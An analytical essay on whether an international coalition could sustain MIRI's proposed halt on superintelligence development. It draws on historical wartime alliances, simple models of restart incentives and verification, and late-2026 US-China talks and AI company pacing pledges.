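| First World War, 1914–18 | Russia and Japan | Russia left the war in March 1918, and Japanese troops landed in Siberia that year |
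| Second World War, 1939–45 | The Soviet Union and the Western powers | They were in a cold war by 1947 |
| Against Japan, 1936–46 | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | They clashed in 1941 and returned to full civil war in 1946 |
| Against ISIS, 2014–19 | Turkey and Syria's Kurdish militia | Turkey attacked the militia in 2018 and 2019 |

In at least four of the seven cases, a member left or attacked a partner while the common enemy was still fighting. In the larger set of alliances that Leeds and Savun studied, more than twice as many ended in violation as ended on schedule, which suggests the same pattern. A continuing threat therefore does not guarantee that a coalition will hold. A coalition can also outlive the threat it formed against, as NATO did.

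MIRI's claim also leaves out how coalitions end. Britain and France parted peacefully after the Crimean War, but members of 12 of the 26 winning coalitions since 1815 later fought each other. Whether former partners stayed at peace would matter a great deal if they were free to build superintelligence.

MIRI accepts that a halt might have to last for decades. By the dates MIRI gives, the seven coalitions lasted about four and a half years on average, and the longest lasted ten. The coalitions are better evidence that rivals can join forces than that they can stay together for decades.

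### When the goal would be met

A halt, like deterrence, would have no event such as an enemy's surrender to mark its success. MIRI still intends the halt to end once researchers have solved the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, so the members would have to decide for themselves when that had happened.

If every member had to agree to a restart, a single government could prolong the halt indefinitely. Under majority rule, some members would have to either accept a risk they thought intolerable or leave the coalition.

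Tying the end to safety is better than setting a fixed date in one respect, because the members cannot reason backward from a known last day. But they would notice when a restart was getting close, and would then have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. A restart would also give them new work to do together, since each would want to inspect what the others were building. They would have to renew the coalition around that work just when they had the strongest reasons to compete.

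MIRI notes that coalition members often plan for the peace while they are still fighting, as the Allies did at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which designed a new international financial system. The Soviet Union attended but never ratified the agreements, so early planning did not keep it in the postwar system.

### If members judge the danger differently

Governments have changed their minds about AI risk quickly. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus 2025) describes how, in 2023, a process set up by the G7 group of rich democracies produced a code of conduct for AI developers that covered tests for models that copy themselves. The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration, rivalry with China, industry pressure and growing evidence that AI was useful. By November 2026 Trump himself was talking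 about guardrails.

A successful halt could make such changes more likely, because after years without a disaster it would be hard to tell whether the halt had prevented one, just as it is hard to tell whether an alliance that was never attacked deterred an attack.

Governments may also disagree about a restart because they expect to gain different amounts from it, even if they agree on the danger. Suppose a restart that goes well is worth *G* to a state, a catastrophe costs it *L*, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*. The state prefers a restart to a permanent halt when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or

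*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

In an invented example where *L* is 90 for every state, a state that expects to lead and gain 10 would accept any risk below 10%. A state that expects to follow and gain 2 would accept only a risk below about 2.2%. If both put the risk at 4%, the leader would vote to restart and the follower would refuse. If they had agreed to share the gains equally, each would expect 6 and accept a risk below about 6.3%, so they would agree to restart at 4% and to wait at 8%.

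France's interests may have affected its judgement about regulating AI. It proposed extending the European Union's AI law to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its founders, a former minister, had warned that the law could kill the company.

Equal shares would not help if one state estimated the risk at 4% and the other at 15%. Inspectors could show both states the same test results but could not make them agree on how much evidence was enough. The members could reduce this problem by writing the safety tests before anyone knew whose model would pass them. They could also gather new evidence through a staged restart, allowing slightly more powerful systems each time, although a system's safety at one stage would not prove that a much more capable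 one was safe.

### If one member gains a hidden lead

A member could secretly continue its research during the halt and be well ahead when it ended. This sudden shift in power would create a commitment problem. Even an honest government could start a secret programme for fear of falling behind.

Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret programme. A programme that ran for ten years would have about a 3% chance of staying hidden, but one that started a year before the restart would have a 70% chance. To deter cheating in that last year, the penalty for being caught would have to be more than about 2.3 times the value of success (0.7/0.3). Doubling the inspectors' chance to 60% would reduce the necessary penalty to about 0.7 times that value. Inspections should therefore increase as a restart approaches, even though members may be tempted to relax them then.

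Verification also depends on where inspectors can go. After the First World War the Allies banned Germany from having an air force, and their inspectors worked in Germany until 1927. From 1925 the German army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go.

A country's computing power can also be abroad. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres overseas would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Inspectors who checked only legally imported chips inside China would have missed around two-fifths of the total. Research ideas are even harder to inspect, because a better training method may need only a few people and modest equipment until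 someone uses it at scale.

Restarting in stages could make a hidden lead less dangerous, because gradual shifts in power are easier to tolerate than sudden ones. It would also give each side time to examine the other's systems before the next increase. But the stages would not restrain a state whose secret lead was already so large that it could ignore them.

### Who may build first, and who benefits

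The members might agree that restarting was safe but disagree about who should go first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead so they can shape the rules for AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his earlier idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies that would use export controls against autocracies.

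China would probably not join a halt on those terms. Countries can divide the income from AI, but only one can be first, and being first may be worth far more than any share of the income. Bulgaria and Greece had a similar problem because both wanted Salonika.

The members could build the system jointly, with each country controlling equipment that the others needed, so that no country got it first. An agreement to share the benefits could also promise money, medicines or access to the system to countries that stayed out of the race. Inspectors could check payments and count chips fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a partner was also using the system to design weapons.

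The states' promises to share the benefits would be most credible while each state could still stop the others from continuing. Proceeding in stages would help preserve that ability for a time, particularly if states had to hand over the agreed benefits before moving to the next stage. Once one state could do without the others, they could count on it to share only what it still wanted to give.

### Whether the coalition could form at all

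MIRI accepts that critics could reasonably say the threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. It expects the threat to become clearer, and suggests imagining a data centre full of AI geniuses as a hostile foreign power. But a company from a member state would probably have built that data centre, on that state's territory and with its government's support. The coalition would therefore have to stop its own members from creating the enemy, which wartime coalitions do not usually have to do.

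MIRI's examples also leave out rivals who faced a common danger and failed to unite. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union negotiated over an alliance against Germany. They could not agree, and in August the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany. Churchill's change of heart came almost two years later, after Germany had attacked the Soviet Union. In nearly all of MIRI's seven cases, the rivals joined forces only after the enemy had launched an invasion. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, waiting for an equally clear warning could be fatal.

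Experts disagree about how the close race between the U.S. and China affects cooperation. Goldstein and Salib argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that China's progress makes collaboration the rational American response. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

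Both arguments can be right. When rivals are nearly level, each has less reason to count on winning, and an equal split seems fair. But each has a good enough chance of winning to be tempted to race. Cooperation becomes more attractive only if both think the race itself could be disastrous.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but not a halt. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a first dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The two sides also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces both governments' statements. The Chinese statement calls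 the talks an "AI Dialogue" but describes the same two steps.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said both sides should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

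Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details or dates (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). It is unclear whether the meeting also counted as the round of the dialogue due that month.

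Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It extends an earlier agreement between Joe Biden and Xi to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions.

The AI talks depend partly on trade relations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. On 24 November China nevertheless extended its pause on export curbs for some critical minerals. The trade truce runs out in January, and a quarrel over chips could end the AI talks even if both governments still found them useful. Trump and Xi are due to meet again before the truce expires, at the G20 summit in Miami in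 December.

### What the laboratories have promised

Companies face much the same problem as governments. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the tools for a joint slowdown do not yet exist. If this is right, governments could not reliably verify MIRI's halt today.

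On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace that day, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking itself.

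In the most concrete step, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will wait longer if its safety measures are not ready. Smaller research projects continue, so the next model may arrive less than six weeks late. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a leading model before using that model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait about 60 to 90 days.

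OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system may be, which would rise as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A staged restart between countries would need a measure that both sides trusted, and companies within one country do not yet have one.

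Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 3 December, six companies set dates for carrying out the voluntary accord they had signed at the White House in September (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

| Step | Who | Status in early December 2026 |
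|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining | Anthropic | In effect until at least January |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | A trial on the company's own terms |
| Outside auditors | Six companies | A voluntary promise, due by 31 December |
| Incident channel | United States and China | Agreed, without public rules for its use |
| Human control of military decisions | United States and China | Declared, without known monitoring |
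| "Joint guardrails" | United States and China | Announced, without any published content |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Anthropic | A proposal that needs a law |
| Limit on superintelligence | OpenAI | A proposal without a shared measure or an enforcer |

Only the first four rows commit anyone to a particular action, and none of them requires a company or government to stop if its rival does. The companies may not be free to agree to that themselves, because an agreement between competitors to slow down might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal.

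Amodei proposes making the rules compulsory for all leading developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, objects that large companies could afford to comply while start-ups could not. Others think the rules would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which is closer to what MIRI wants. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears an authoritarian state would develop the technology first.
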